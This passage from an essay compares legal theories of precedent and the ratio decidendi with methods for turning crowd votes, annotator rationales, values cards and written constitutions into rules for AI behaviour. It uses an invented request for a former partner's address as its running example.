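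The former partner's case has the same structure, with the two restrictions in place of r1 and r2. A court following *Mandel* would treat the vote as settling requests that involve both lack of consent and a history of conflict. It would not assume that either alone was enough, even if a commentator had persuasively explained the vote in terms of consent.

### Emergency orders

The Supreme Court also rules on urgent applications, often to suspend a lower court's ruling while an appeal continues. Critics call this the shadow docket. Morales (2026), in *A Troubling Milestone*, reports that in the term that ended in October 2025 the Court for the first time decided more cases this way than after oral argument. The justices seldom explained these decisions. According to Bannon (2026), in *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump*, the Court sided with the administration in 80% of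 its emergency rulings, often without giving its reasons.

The outcome can rule out some reasons here too. To win a suspension, an applicant normally has to show both a fair prospect of eventually winning the case and a risk of irreparable harm. An unexplained refusal may mean only that one of these was missing, whereas an unexplained grant suggests that the majority accepted both. But a fair prospect of winning can rest on several arguments. The government might be likely to win because its policy is lawful, because the plaintiffs sued in the wrong court, or because the judge's order was too broad.

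In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court let President Trump remove three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission whom a statute protected from dismissal without good cause. A lower court had ordered their reinstatement. The majority held that the case was "squarely controlled" by *Trump v. Wilcox*, an order it had issued two months earlier about members of two other agencies. It wrote that interim orders do not finally settle the legal question but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

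In *Wilcox*, the majority had judged that letting a removed officer keep exercising executive power risked more harm to the government than removal would cause to the officer. The majority said the safety commission exercised executive power in a similar way, and it saw no other relevant difference between the cases. A lower court could apply that reason because the majority had stated it in *Wilcox*, though briefly.

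Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought this was far too little. *Wilcox* contained one sentence hinting at the underlying legal question and two on the balance of harms. The new order relied on *Wilcox* alone, and next time the majority would have two thinly reasoned orders to cite. She called this "layering nothing on nothing". She also pointed to an order from the previous week that let the president continue dismantling the Department of Education. That order did not state any valid ground the majority may have had, such as the breadth of the lower court's injunction.

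Commentators noticed the importance of the sentence about like cases. The podcast Divided Argument quoted the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who called it the Court's most extensive explanation of how and why interim orders bind lower courts. In *169. Emergency Orders as Precedents*, Vladeck found a serious flaw in the Court's logic.

A month later the justices disagreed about how far an earlier order applied, even though it had stated its main reason. In *Department of Education v. California*, the U.S. Supreme Court had suspended a ruling on cancelled government grants because the district court probably lacked the power to order payment, as such claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Another district judge, William Young, then heard a challenge to cancelled research grants and stressed that *California* was only an interim order. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public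 Health Association* (2025), the Court suspended his ruling on the grants by five votes to four.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that lower courts are "never free to defy" the Court's decisions. In his view, the reasoning of an interim decision, its ratio decidendi, has weight in later cases even though the result is provisional. Chief Justice Roberts, with three colleagues, thought that *California* did not govern because Young had struck down the agency's general directives as well as the individual cancellations. Justice Barrett, whose vote decided the matter, sent the claims about grants to the Court of Federal Claims and left the challenge to the directives in the district court.

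Lower-court judges complained that the Court was asking too much of them. In September 2025, Young apologised from the bench and said he had not intended to defy a precedent. The next day Judge Allison Burroughs, ruling for Harvard in a dispute over its grants, wrote that the emergency rulings had not been models of clarity. She found it unhelpful to accuse district judges of defiance when they were trying to reconcile settled precedents with interim orders that seemed to set those precedents aside with little explanation. At a hearing that month, Judge James Wynn of a federal appeal court said that the justices were telling lower courts nothing. In July 2026, Morales wrote that emergency decisions had thrown the lower courts' work into turmoil.

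### Elimination applied to crowd votes

Courts handle acquittals and summary affirmances in much the same way. They list the grounds that the record left open and rule out those that could not have produced the outcome. If one remains, as in *Ashe*, they treat it as the reason for the decision. If several remain, they treat the decision as settling only what it must have settled whichever ground it rested on.

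In the former partner's case, r3 is ruled out because the user had no plan to go to the address tonight. Lack of consent, the history of conflict, and the two together remain possible reasons. A careful lawyer with no other evidence therefore ends up with the same eight combinations as someone who applies the result model and never asks about reasons.

Courts can sometimes infer more about the reason for a verdict because a trial produces records that a crowd vote does not. Pleadings set out what each side claims and disputes. Jury instructions specify which findings require which verdict, and in *Ashe* they ruled out the possibility that the jurors had acquitted because someone else took Knight's money. The law also limits the issues to the elements of the offence, since a jury that follows its instructions can acquit only if the prosecution has failed to prove one of them. A Federal Judicial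 Center text on precedent sets a similar requirement for judges' decisions, which bind only on issues that were "presented, considered and decided", not on others the court could have addressed.

Someone voting on Arena has no such list. The voter may prefer a reply because it is accurate, short, friendly or neatly laid out, or for some reason nobody has thought of, and the record doesn't show that any of these was in dispute. An annotator who has to choose the more harmless reply has a narrower question, but still no list of the harms that count. Ruling out some reasons proves little when there may be others that nobody wrote down. In the invented case, the voters may have refused because the user sounded angry, which is not among the six factors.

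The method suits some online decisions better. Suppose a forum allows moderators to remove a comment only for breaking one of five published rules. If a removed comment plainly complies with four of them, the fifth must explain the removal. As with a jury, this inference assumes that the moderators followed the rules, but an individual moderator may have acted out of irritation.

A developer could tell voters beforehand, much as a judge instructs a jury, that lack of consent alone is never enough for a refusal. If the voters followed that instruction, their vote to refuse must have rested at least partly on the history of conflict, so it clearly would not cover the school friend's request. But the developer would have decided the question about consent by writing the instruction, and would have learned nothing about the voters' view of that question.

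## The view that the people who judge must state the reason

On the third view, a verdict can guide later decisions only if the people who gave it also explain it. The developer could ask the voters whether lack of consent was enough. Annotators on some projects already write a short explanation, called a rationale, for each label.

### A flurk in a glooben

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, argue for rationales with an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators compare AI replies and explain their choices. A user writes a nonsense message, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the model apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks for the message in English. In the other, longer reply, it offers to help, identifies "flurk" and "glooben" as the words it doesn't understand, and asks for more context.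 The annotator preferred the longer reply.

The annotator's rationale was about tone, though someone who saw only the label might conclude that the annotator liked detail. The annotator found the short reply "a little snarky", thought the request for English was dismissive, and considered the longer reply more open to a user who might be playing around. The annotator also said both replies were polite, so ordinary politeness wasn't the reason.

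The two explanations lead to different choices in other cases. Suppose another user types a line of nonsense, and the two replies are a single warm sentence and a detailed but sarcastic paragraph. A developer who thought the first annotator wanted detail would choose the paragraph, while one who had read the rationale would choose the sentence.

A lawyer's process of elimination can't identify the reason for the annotator's preference, because the preferred reply was both more detailed and friendlier. The annotator was best placed to know which difference mattered, and writing it down took a few sentences. Devlin J took a similar view of judges who give several reasons.

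The usual objection to requiring reasons is that they are expensive to collect, which is why Chen and Zhang left them out of Case Law Grounding. But a rationale is much shorter than a legal argument, and Zhang and colleagues collected rationales on a large scale. Whether people report their reasons accurately is a separate empirical question.

### Grounded Constitutional AI

Bell and colleagues use rationales to draft a constitution, which in AI development is a list of principles in ordinary language that developers use to train a model. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), starts from the labels alone. A language model guesses principles that could explain the choices, and the method keeps those that best predict the labels. From the flurk label, the model might well guess that replies should be more detailed. Bell and colleagues' own method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI),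 starts from the rationales instead:

1. A language model rewrites each rationale as one or more general principles. One annotator, for example, preferred a reply that set out a structured plan for explaining a topic, and the model turned this into a principle about providing a clear and detailed plan.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings by comparing their embeddings.
3. A language model summarises the five most central principles in each group as a single principle.
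4. A language model applies each summary to the original comparisons. It picks the reply that fits the principle better, or abstains if the principle isn't relevant. The method then keeps the principles with the highest scores.

The score is the number of correct predictions divided by nine more than the number of relevant comparisons. The added nine penalises principles that are rarely relevant. A principle that is right in all three of its relevant comparisons scores 3/12, or 0.25, while one that is right in 700 out of 1,000 scores 0.69.

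Only half of the final constitution comes from these rationales. The rest comes from PRISM, a survey in which people described in their own words how AI should behave in general. Bell and colleagues added it because annotators who compare ordinary replies seldom mention dangers that current models already avoid. The survey statements have no labels to predict, so the method ranks groups of statements by how closely the statements in each group agree.

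For the evaluation, 51 people compared a ten-principle GCAI constitution with a ten-principle ICAI one.

| Question | Favoured GCAI | Favoured ICAI | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which has the stronger moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which would you prefer for yourself? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which would you prefer for governing AI across the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
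| Which could a diverse community more reasonably accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The participants clearly preferred the GCAI constitution to the ICAI one, but Bell and colleagues had both replaced guesses with rationales and added the survey statements. The added statements may explain most of this preference. When participants gave reasons for their preferences, all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI, and these themes are much more common in the survey than in the rationales. Safety came up in 10.7% of the PRISM statements but only 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 rationales, and fairness in 11.5% against 0.7%. The ICAI constitution consists almost entirely of advice on style and helpfulness, such as using paragraphs and answering the question directly. Bell and colleagues do not report a comparison between ICAI and a constitution built from rationales alone, which would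 be needed to isolate the effect of rationales.

A second survey, in which 50 people rated principles one at a time, provided no evidence in favor of rationales. The ICAI principles had slightly higher averages on all nine measures, but most differences were small enough to be due to chance. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. Participants may also have noticed gaps only when they saw a whole list. For example, ten sensible rules about style can each earn a high rating, but a reader of the whole list may still object that none deals with harm.

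Bell and colleagues then trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model, one on each constitution. The copies performed almost identically on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (62.4% for GCAI and 62.1% for ICAI), and on BBQ, a test of social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). The MMLU result isn't surprising, since principles about conduct are unlikely to teach a model chemistry or law. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI model's replies and 37% of the ICAI model's. Only the GCAI constitution includes a principle against harmful information, so this result has the same two possible explanations as the survey result.

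Using GCAI to recover the reason for a particular verdict also poses a problem. By the third step, the method has merged the flurk rationale with others into a principle that no longer identifies the case it came from. The fourth step selects principles by how well they predict labels. Principles about detail and about tone both predict the flurk label, so this step can't show which of them the annotator had in mind. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same labels equally well, and they regard this as an inherent limit of working from annotations. They also treat the constitution as a draft that the people it affects would need to discuss and ratify.

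The flurk example is therefore a better argument for keeping each rationale with its case than for turning rationales into a constitution. A developer with the votes on the former partner's address could easily store each voter's comment next to the vote. If a voter wrote that the former partner had never agreed to this, the developer would know that the voter cited lack of consent, but not whether the voter thought it was a sufficient reason by itself. The flurk rationale has the same gap. The annotator called the preferred reply only "slightly better" and didn't say whether a friendly tone would also make up for a factual mistake.

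### Values cards

An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a comment box. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe a way to conduct such interviews with a chatbot, called Moral Graph Elicitation. They wanted public input into AI training to be as inclusive as a vote but have the "articulacy and specificity of court decisions". The method's basic unit is the values card, a short record of what a person attends to when choosing in a given context. Since they had court decisions in mind, a card might serve as the stated reason for a verdict.

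Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is only a practical requirement, but the preference for quiet counts as a value because it reflects something the person cares about in friendship.

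To make values concrete, Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what they pay attention to when they choose. They call each answer an attentional policy. They record each value on a card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of these policies, leaving out any that the person regards as only a means to an end. Two people who both say they value honesty may have quite different cards. One example card, "Epistemic Humility", covers doubts about one's own claims and the line between fact and speculation. Another, "Embodied Authenticity", covers bodily sensations that reveal whether a person fully endorses what they are saying.

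Participants in their trial chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, the user asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on January 6, 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

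Many people begin with a rule or a slogan. In that case the chatbot could ask what good the rule protects, or about a time when the participant lived by it. If the participant couldn't think of one, it could ask about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. The chatbot then checked that the policies mattered to the participant for their own sake. GPT-4 drafted a card, and the participant could edit it until satisfied.

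### From cards to a moral graph

In the next stage, GPT-4 groups cards that could be better or worse versions of the same idea and writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one card to another. Each story identifies something that both cards are really about and explains how the second card serves it better. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser (yes, no or not sure).

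Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. This may be because the first clarifies what mattered about the second, or because it balances the second against something else that matters. When a majority agrees that a move made the person wiser, the method adds a link from the old card to the new one. Each link applies only in a particular context, which a language model describes in a short phrase such as "When advising someone in distress".

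The resulting network, the moral graph, is formally a collection G = (S, C, U, V, E) of scenarios, contexts, users, values and edges, where an edge is a link between two cards in a context. To find the leading cards in each context, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A card gets a high score if other cards with high scores link to it. Suppose some participants judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A. Both sets of judgments then raise D's score, even if nobody compared D with B. Counting the votes for each card separately would lose this information.

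PageRank made a difference to at least one card in the trial, "Informed Autonomy", which came up most often in conversations with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more participants took part, the card rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can bring out the values of people with relevant experience without choosing experts beforehand, though one card on one question is weak evidence for that.

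### The trial

The trial involved 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation, who typically took about 15 minutes. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values and 100 links between them. Only one small group of links formed a cycle, in which each value counts as wiser than the one before it and the first as wiser than the last.

Among the participants, 97% arrived at a card and 89.1% felt well represented. In *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial from the Meaning Alignment Institute, where Klingefjord and Edelman work, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking.

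The judgments about wisdom are harder to interpret. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a participant's "yes" may partly reflect a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also showed each participant their own card placed between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. In an appendix, they describe this result as participants endorsing the wiser card over their own, which is a stronger claim, because a person can agree that their card was placed fairly and still prefer it to the wiser one.

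Another test examined whether cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants saw a mixture of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and picked the ones they thought it would be wise to apply in their own scenario. They picked cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% of the time against 38.2%). However, the software had already selected cards close in meaning to the participant's own card, so the similar rates may show only that people like cards that resemble theirs.

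If the result holds up, it is good news for anyone training a general-purpose assistant, which will meet many situations that no interview covered. But a card that suits both a question about homework and one about abortion probably doesn't identify what was decisive in either, so the result is less useful for finding the reason for a particular decision.

### A values card compared with a ratio

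A court's ratio and a values card both apply in specified circumstances and have some definite content, and a reader can trace both to their authors. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the moral graph so that an auditor could trace each leading card back to what individual participants said. The differences between a ratio and a card appear when someone tries to use the card to decide a case.

| Feature | Ratio | Values card |
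| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | A court's decision in a particular case | An interview about a scenario |
| Where it applies | Wherever the conditions in the ruling hold | In a context described by a short phrase |
| Content | A rule that leads from certain facts to a result | A list of things to pay attention to |
| Link to a verdict | It has to support the result of the case | The card records no verdict |
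| Opposing considerations | It prevailed over those present in the case | The card doesn't rank them |
| How it can change | A later court distinguishes or overrules the case | Participants judge another card wiser |

The most important difference is that participants gave no verdict. The chatbot asked them what ChatGPT should consider, but never asked them to vote for or against a particular reply and then explain the vote. A card therefore records what matters in a kind of situation, not why someone decided a case as they did.

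One conversation from the trial shows how a verdict can be lost. A participant answered the question about abortion by saying that life is sacred, that the girl should not do it, and that she "would be committing murder". After the interview, this participant's card joined a part of the graph concerned with religion, where the leading card was "Faith-anchored personal growth". That card directs ChatGPT to consider the girl's personal relationship with her faith and the importance of her own conscience. An adviser could consider both carefully and support either decision, whereas the participant's first answer allowed only one.

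Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a strength. People who disagree about abortion can agree that a girl's conscience matters, and a method that gets past slogans can reveal that agreement. The agreement isn't enough for a court, which has to decide which party wins, or for a developer who wants to know what a vote to refuse means for the next request.

A card is more useful when the choice is between two ways of replying. If the flurk annotator had produced a card about staying open to playful users, a reader could use it to pick the friendlier of the two replies. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training a model in a similar way, with annotators or a language model rating how well each reply follows the leading card for the context. Cards are least useful for decisions such as whether to refuse, where people who attend to the same things can reach opposite conclusions.

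Edelman and Klingefjord's later work has not closed this gap. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) present values cards as one of several "thick models of value", which are structured representations of values that go beyond preferences or free text. They criticise constitutions made of plain sentences for lacking the precedents and procedures of interpretation that law has. But they say that their own approach has "few existing implementations", and that Moral Graph Elicitation does not include using the leading values to produce or select a reply. They list as an open question whether values in this form can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse.

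### A card for the former partner's case

Suppose a chatbot interviews one of the people who voted against giving out the former partner's address. It asks what an assistant should pay attention to when someone wants another person's address, and the voter ends up with this card:

*Looking out for people outside the conversation.* Help the user without forgetting someone who can't speak up.

- WISHES of the person whose address the user wants
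- SIGNS that contact could restart an old quarrel
- WAYS for the user to meet a real need without direct contact

The first item concerns lack of consent (r1), the second the history of conflict (r2), and the third the court papers (h2). The card looks like a reasonable account of why someone would refuse, and the voter may well feel that it represents them.

But another person could accept all of it and still vote to help. The address is already public, and the user could give it to a professional who delivers court papers, so the two former partners would never have to meet. This person has considered the former partner's wishes, the old quarrel and the alternatives to direct contact, but has weighed them differently.

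The card doesn't settle the request for the old school friend's address either. The friend hasn't agreed to share it, so the first item is relevant, but nothing suggests a quarrel. One reader may refuse because the friend hasn't consented, while another may help, guessing that the friend would be glad to hear from the user. Both are considering the friend's wishes, as the card requires, but neither can learn from it whether the lack of consent outweighs the fact that the address is public.

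### What the card would need

To turn the card into a stated reason for the vote, the developer would have to add a link to the case, a check that the card leads to the verdict, and a ranking of the winning considerations above the losing ones.

The link between the reason and the verdict is the easiest part to establish. The record would identify the former partner's request and the vote to refuse it, and the interviewer would ask the voter, "What made you refuse this request?" The question is about this refusal because people who are asked what assistants should consider in general may list everything that might matter, including things that played no part in the vote.

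The Meaning Alignment Institute has built something like this link for the output of a language model. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune an open model and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the final report on the grant gives no results. In December 2024 the institute presented such a model, WiseLLaMa-8B, which it had made from Meta's Llama 3.1. The training data came from a stronger language model, which identified what deserved attention in each user's situation and wrote a suitable answer. The cards from the 500 Americans were not the training data.

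WiseLLaMa-8B labels parts of its own answers. Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, the model's documentation, explains that the labels attach a situation and a consideration to a particular stretch of text. In its example, a sentence recommending extreme sports has the situation "forbidden thrills" and a consideration about feeling fully alive. A reader can therefore see which consideration goes with which sentence. That is closer to a ratio than a card with no decision attached is. But the model writes the label, not a person who judged a case, and the label alone doesn't prove that the consideration shaped the sentence.

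The institute asked 78 crowd workers to evaluate the model's answers. The workers found the answers more interesting and novel, but the institute calls its findings "by no means conclusive" as evidence that the model acts consistently on clear values. In one of the institute's examples, which resembles the former partner's case, a user wants revenge on an ex-partner, and the model may steer them towards writing in a journal or making some gesture of repair. This may be better than a flat refusal, but it doesn't answer the yes-or-no question that the crowd was voting on.

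The Meaning Alignment Institute's more recent projects, according to its list of posts, include AI intermediaries for markets and a social app for research on them. In the institute's *Model Integrity and Character* (February 2026), Klingefjord returned to the problem of linking values to decisions. Discussing the constitution Anthropic had published for its model Claude, he asked how anyone could trace a mistake back to the value that produced it. He praised the constitution for describing honesty in detail, but thought it needed a formal account of what counts as a value and how values relate to one another.

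The second addition is a check that the card leads readers to the verdict. The developer could give the card and the former partner's request to new readers who don't know how the crowd voted, and ask what the assistant should do. A second group would see the request without the card. Suppose 60% of the second group say it should refuse. If 90% of the readers with the card say so, the card explains a good deal of the vote. If only 62% do, the card is compatible with the vote but barely changes what people would have decided without it.

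This check can expose a card that is too vague, but it can't identify the right one. The former partner's case involves both consent and old quarrels, so a card about either might lead nearly everyone to refuse. The voter still has to say which consideration they relied on.

The school friend's request depends on the third addition, a ranking. The developer needs to know which consideration outweighed the public address and the court papers.

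The links in a moral graph don't supply this ranking, because they express a different relation. Suppose another participant has a card about making sure that people can use the courts, and a majority judges the card about people outside the conversation to be wiser "when someone asks for another person's address". By the definition of "wiser", anyone who has learned to choose by the second card no longer needs the first in that context. That goes much further than what the crowd decided, which was only that the user's court papers were not enough in this case. Access to the courts could still matter when someone wants an address, and the crowd might have voted the other way if a court had ordered disclosure (h3).

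A narrower context would reduce this problem. For example, the phrase "when a user asks for the address of a former partner who hasn't agreed and with whom they have quarrelled" lists conditions much as a ratio does. But the link would still compare two cards, and someone would have to work out what the winning card requires.

It is simpler to ask the voter for the ranking directly. After the vote to refuse, the form could ask which considerations were enough to outweigh the public address and the court papers:

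| Voter's answer | Resulting ranking | School friend's request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of consent was enough by itself | r1 outweighs h1 and h2 together | Refuse |
| The history of conflict was enough by itself | r2 outweighs h1 and h2 together | Not settled |
| Either would have been enough | r1 and r2 each outweigh h1 and h2 together | Refuse |
| Only the two together were enough | r1 and r2 combined outweigh h1 and h2 together | Not settled |

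Only the first and third answers settle the school friend's request, because under them lack of consent is enough by itself. The third also records the situation in which Wambaugh's test failed.

A question like this takes seconds, compared with 15 minutes for the interview, and it records the reason with the vote. The developer must list the possible considerations beforehand, so the question should also allow answers that aren't on the list. A voter who refused because the user sounded angry could write that down. If voters choose different rows, the developer also needs a way to combine their answers.

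## The view that later users of a case decide its reason

If the developer never asked the voters for a ranking, or asked and got four different answers, someone still has to decide what the vote on the former partner's address stands for. On the fourth view, precedent normally works this way, because a case gets a settled ratio only as later courts apply it, extend it or refuse to extend it.

### Stone's levels of generality

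Julius Stone, who taught law in Sydney, made the best-known argument for this view in a 1959 article, *The Ratio of the Ratio Decidendi*. He was replying to Goodhart and used *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case of the snail in the ginger beer, as an example.

Stone listed nine facts about the case and described most of them in several ways. The cause of the harm could be described as a dead snail, any snail, any noxious foreign body or any noxious element. The defendant could be described as a manufacturer who sold nationally through shops, any manufacturer, anyone paid to work on the product or anyone who dealt with it. The plaintiff could be described as a Scots widow, a woman, an adult or a human being.

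The outcome is consistent with all of these. A reader choosing only which of the nine facts mattered has 511 possible combinations. Choosing among four descriptions for just three of the facts gives 64 versions of the rule. Most versions are silly. Nobody believes, for example, that manufacturers owe a duty only to widows. Readers reject that version because they have some idea of why carelessness matters, and they did not get that idea from the facts and the outcome.

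In 1935 the Privy Council, which heard final appeals from Australia, considered the claim of a man who had caught dermatitis from new woollen underwear that contained a leftover chemical. The defence argued, among other things, that *Donoghue*, the snail case, was about food and drink. The judges saw no relevant difference between swallowing something harmful and wearing it next to the skin. After their decision, *Donoghue* covered clothes as well as drinks. If they had accepted the defence's argument, it would have stood for something narrower.

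### A ladder for the former partner's case

The six factors in the former partner's case took for granted that every request is for a home address. Stone's argument applies to that assumption too, because the thing the user asked for also has broader and narrower descriptions:

| What the crowd refused to give out | A request that this description adds |
| --- | --- |
| A former partner's home address | Another user wants an ex-husband's address |
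| Anyone's home address | The request for the old school friend's address |
| Any detail that helps someone find or contact a person | A user wants a former colleague's phone number |
| Any personal information | A user wants a senator's date of birth |

All four descriptions of the original request are true. If the developer chooses the last one and also decides that the reason for the vote was lack of consent, the assistant will have to withhold a senator's date of birth until the senator agrees to share it. Probably few of the voters wanted that, but nothing in the record of the vote rules it out.

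The history of conflict can also be described more or less generally, as a quarrel between former partners, a quarrel between any two people, or any sign that the person would not welcome contact. Combining these three descriptions with the four of the information gives at least twelve rules, each of which explains the vote.

### Levi's moving categories

The American legal scholar Edward Levi thought that the freedom Stone described allowed the law to change with society. *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (Levi, 1949) traces cases about when the supplier of a dangerous article must compensate a stranger injured by it. Judges first treated a loaded gun and a jar of mislabelled poison as dangerous, but not a defective lamp. New York courts later added a scaffold and a coffee urn. In 1916 they added a car with a defective wheel, reasoning that a thing is dangerous if careless manufacture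 is likely to make it injure someone. By then almost any product could count as dangerous, and the old distinction between dangerous and ordinary things no longer decided cases.

Levi called law a "moving classification system". *Describing the Development of Case Law* (Henderson and Bench-Capon, 2019) turns this idea into a three-stage cycle in which judges create a rule, refine it, and replace it when it has too many exceptions. The paper illustrates the cycle with an invented welfare benefit for people who are not expected to work.

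The first claimant is four years old and receives the benefit under a rule that children qualify. When a 17-year-old claims, the judges pay and change "child" in the rule to "minor", which has a sharper boundary. They then pay a 90-year-old under a separate rule for the elderly, and a 20-year-old student as an exception. Eventually they merge the rules and the exception into a single rule that covers anyone outside working age or in continuing full-time education. By then, the reason attributed to the four-year-old's case has changed from being a child to being a minor to being below working age, although the decision to pay has stayed the same.

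On this account, the reason for a verdict can change over decades while the outcome stays the same. A developer could likewise read the vote on the former partner narrowly at first and more broadly once similar votes had accumulated.

### Agreement without a shared reason

The people who judge a case may have left its reason open because they could not have agreed on one. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) argues that lawyers often settle a case by agreeing on the result and a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1996) argues that such agreements are a large part of how people who disagree sharply about basic values can share a legal system.

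One voter in the former partner's case might believe that people have a right to control who knows where they live. Another might reject such rights and care only about preventing harm. They don't have to settle this disagreement to accept that an assistant should not give out the address of an ex with whom the user has fought.

People can also agree on an abstract phrase while disagreeing about its applications. Sunstein (2007) gives freedom of speech as an example in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* and thinks such agreements make it possible to write constitutions. Nearly everyone who voted on the former partner's request, including those who voted to help, could support a principle such as "respect people's privacy."

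The lawyers Sunstein describes share a low-level explanation, but a crowd that votes without comment may not share even that, so whoever applies the vote has to supply one. If the developer records that the crowd recognised a right to control personal information, the developer has decided against any voter who rejects such rights, on a question the vote did not settle. Recording a less abstract reason avoids this.

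Choosing a narrow principle also limits the damage a bad reading can do. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that let the state sterilise people against their will. Justice Holmes relied on an earlier decision that had allowed compulsory vaccination. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which compares legal theory with methods for training AI, recounts Sunstein's criticism of this reasoning. According to Sunstein, Holmes appeared to argue by analogy but was really applying a very general principle of public welfare, and did not test it against narrower principles that might also explain the earlier cases. A principle about stopping the spread of disease, for example, would have explained the vaccination decision without supporting sterilisation.

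But someone who prefers less abstract reasons still has to decide which features of a case matter. Sunstein accepts that any two things are alike in infinitely many ways, so a lawyer who argues from similar cases needs a theory of which similarities count. According to Caputo, Sunstein later conceded that this theory must come from principles, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had maintained.

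### Dworkin's best justification

Dworkin agreed that the reason for a case depends on how later judges interpret it, but he denied that they are free to choose. In the method that *Law's Empire* (1986) calls constructive interpretation, a judge first looks for principles that fit the past decisions, or at least most of the important ones. If several fit, the judge must adopt the one that shows the whole legal record in its best moral light.

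His main example was *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case from the early 1980s. A mother was at home when a road accident killed one of her children and injured the rest of her family. She saw them in hospital about two hours later and suffered severe shock. Courts had already awarded damages for shock suffered at the scene of an accident, and the question was what principle those decisions stood for.

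One possible principle was that people have a right to compensation for shock suffered at the scene but not for shock suffered later. It matched the precedents, but Dworkin rejected it because he could find no principle of justice that would explain the distinction. The two stronger candidates were that careless people owe compensation for all the injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, or that they owe it except when the cost would be ruinous and out of proportion to their fault. Both fitted the precedents, so the judge had to decide which was the better account of what people owe one another.

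On Dworkin's view, a judge who adopts the unlimited principle is mistaken if the limited one justifies the record better, even if the unlimited one fits every earlier outcome and all the other judges agree. Stone gives judges far more choice. On his view, a court that had confined the snail case to food and drink might have been unwise or unjust, but it would not have misread the case, because the facts and the outcome left open whether the principle extended further.

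Stone and Dworkin also differ over a developer who attributes the former partner's vote to lack of consent. For Stone, the vote permits this reading and many others. For Dworkin, the developer has to ask which principle best justifies all the crowd's votes. The answer might be the history of conflict, even if most of the voters were thinking about consent.

The two theories are closer in practice than this suggests, because Dworkin offers no procedure for proving that a judge has made a mistake. He accepted that judges develop their own working theories of law and that their final judgments may be "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". Two conscientious developers could apply his method to the same votes and choose different reasons. Each would have grounds for calling the other wrong, but they would have no way to settle the disagreement.

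### Constitutions and case collections for AI

Caputo pairs each theory with a way of training AI systems. The counterpart to Dworkin's theory is Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares possible replies according to written principles, and developers use its judgments to train another model. Caputo likens Dworkin's test of fit to pretraining, when a model learns patterns from a huge body of text, and the search for the best justification to the later training on principles. Caputo acknowledges that the comparison is loose. A model in pretraining learns even the patterns that Dworkin's judge would discard because they express no principle of justice.

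The pairing helps most with vague principles. Anthropic researchers once trained a model on little more than the principle that it should do what is good for humanity. The model behaved fairly well, but the researchers saw a "potentially huge problem" in leaving AI systems to interpret the principle for themselves. The model is then the later user who decides what the words mean, and people may learn its interpretation only by watching what it does.

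Caputo proposes two remedies. Developers could rank the principles and add higher-order ones for conflicts, such as a rule that majority opinion normally prevails except when a minority's basic rights are at stake. They could also show what each principle means by attaching human decisions on particular cases from many cultures. Caputo admits it is unclear how to train higher-order principles into a model.

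Sunstein's counterpart is case-based reasoning, which a University of Washington team that includes Chen and Zhang has been developing. (Caputo began working with the team after writing the article.) The team's method builds a collection of cases in stages:

1. The researchers gather a few starting cases, such as a request for legal strategy from a mobile game company.
2. Experts compare possible AI responses, from a warning about content policy to specific legal information. They explain what would change their preference, such as learning that many of the players are minors.
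3. A language model writes new versions of each case that vary the features the experts mentioned.
4. Members of the public judge the responses to the new cases.

The experts decide in advance which differences the public's verdicts can reveal. If the experts on the former partner's case mention consent and court papers but not past conflict, the language model will not write a version in which the two people have never quarrelled, and the public cannot show that the quarrel mattered. Caputo objects that this narrows the possible meanings of a case to those a small group has thought of.

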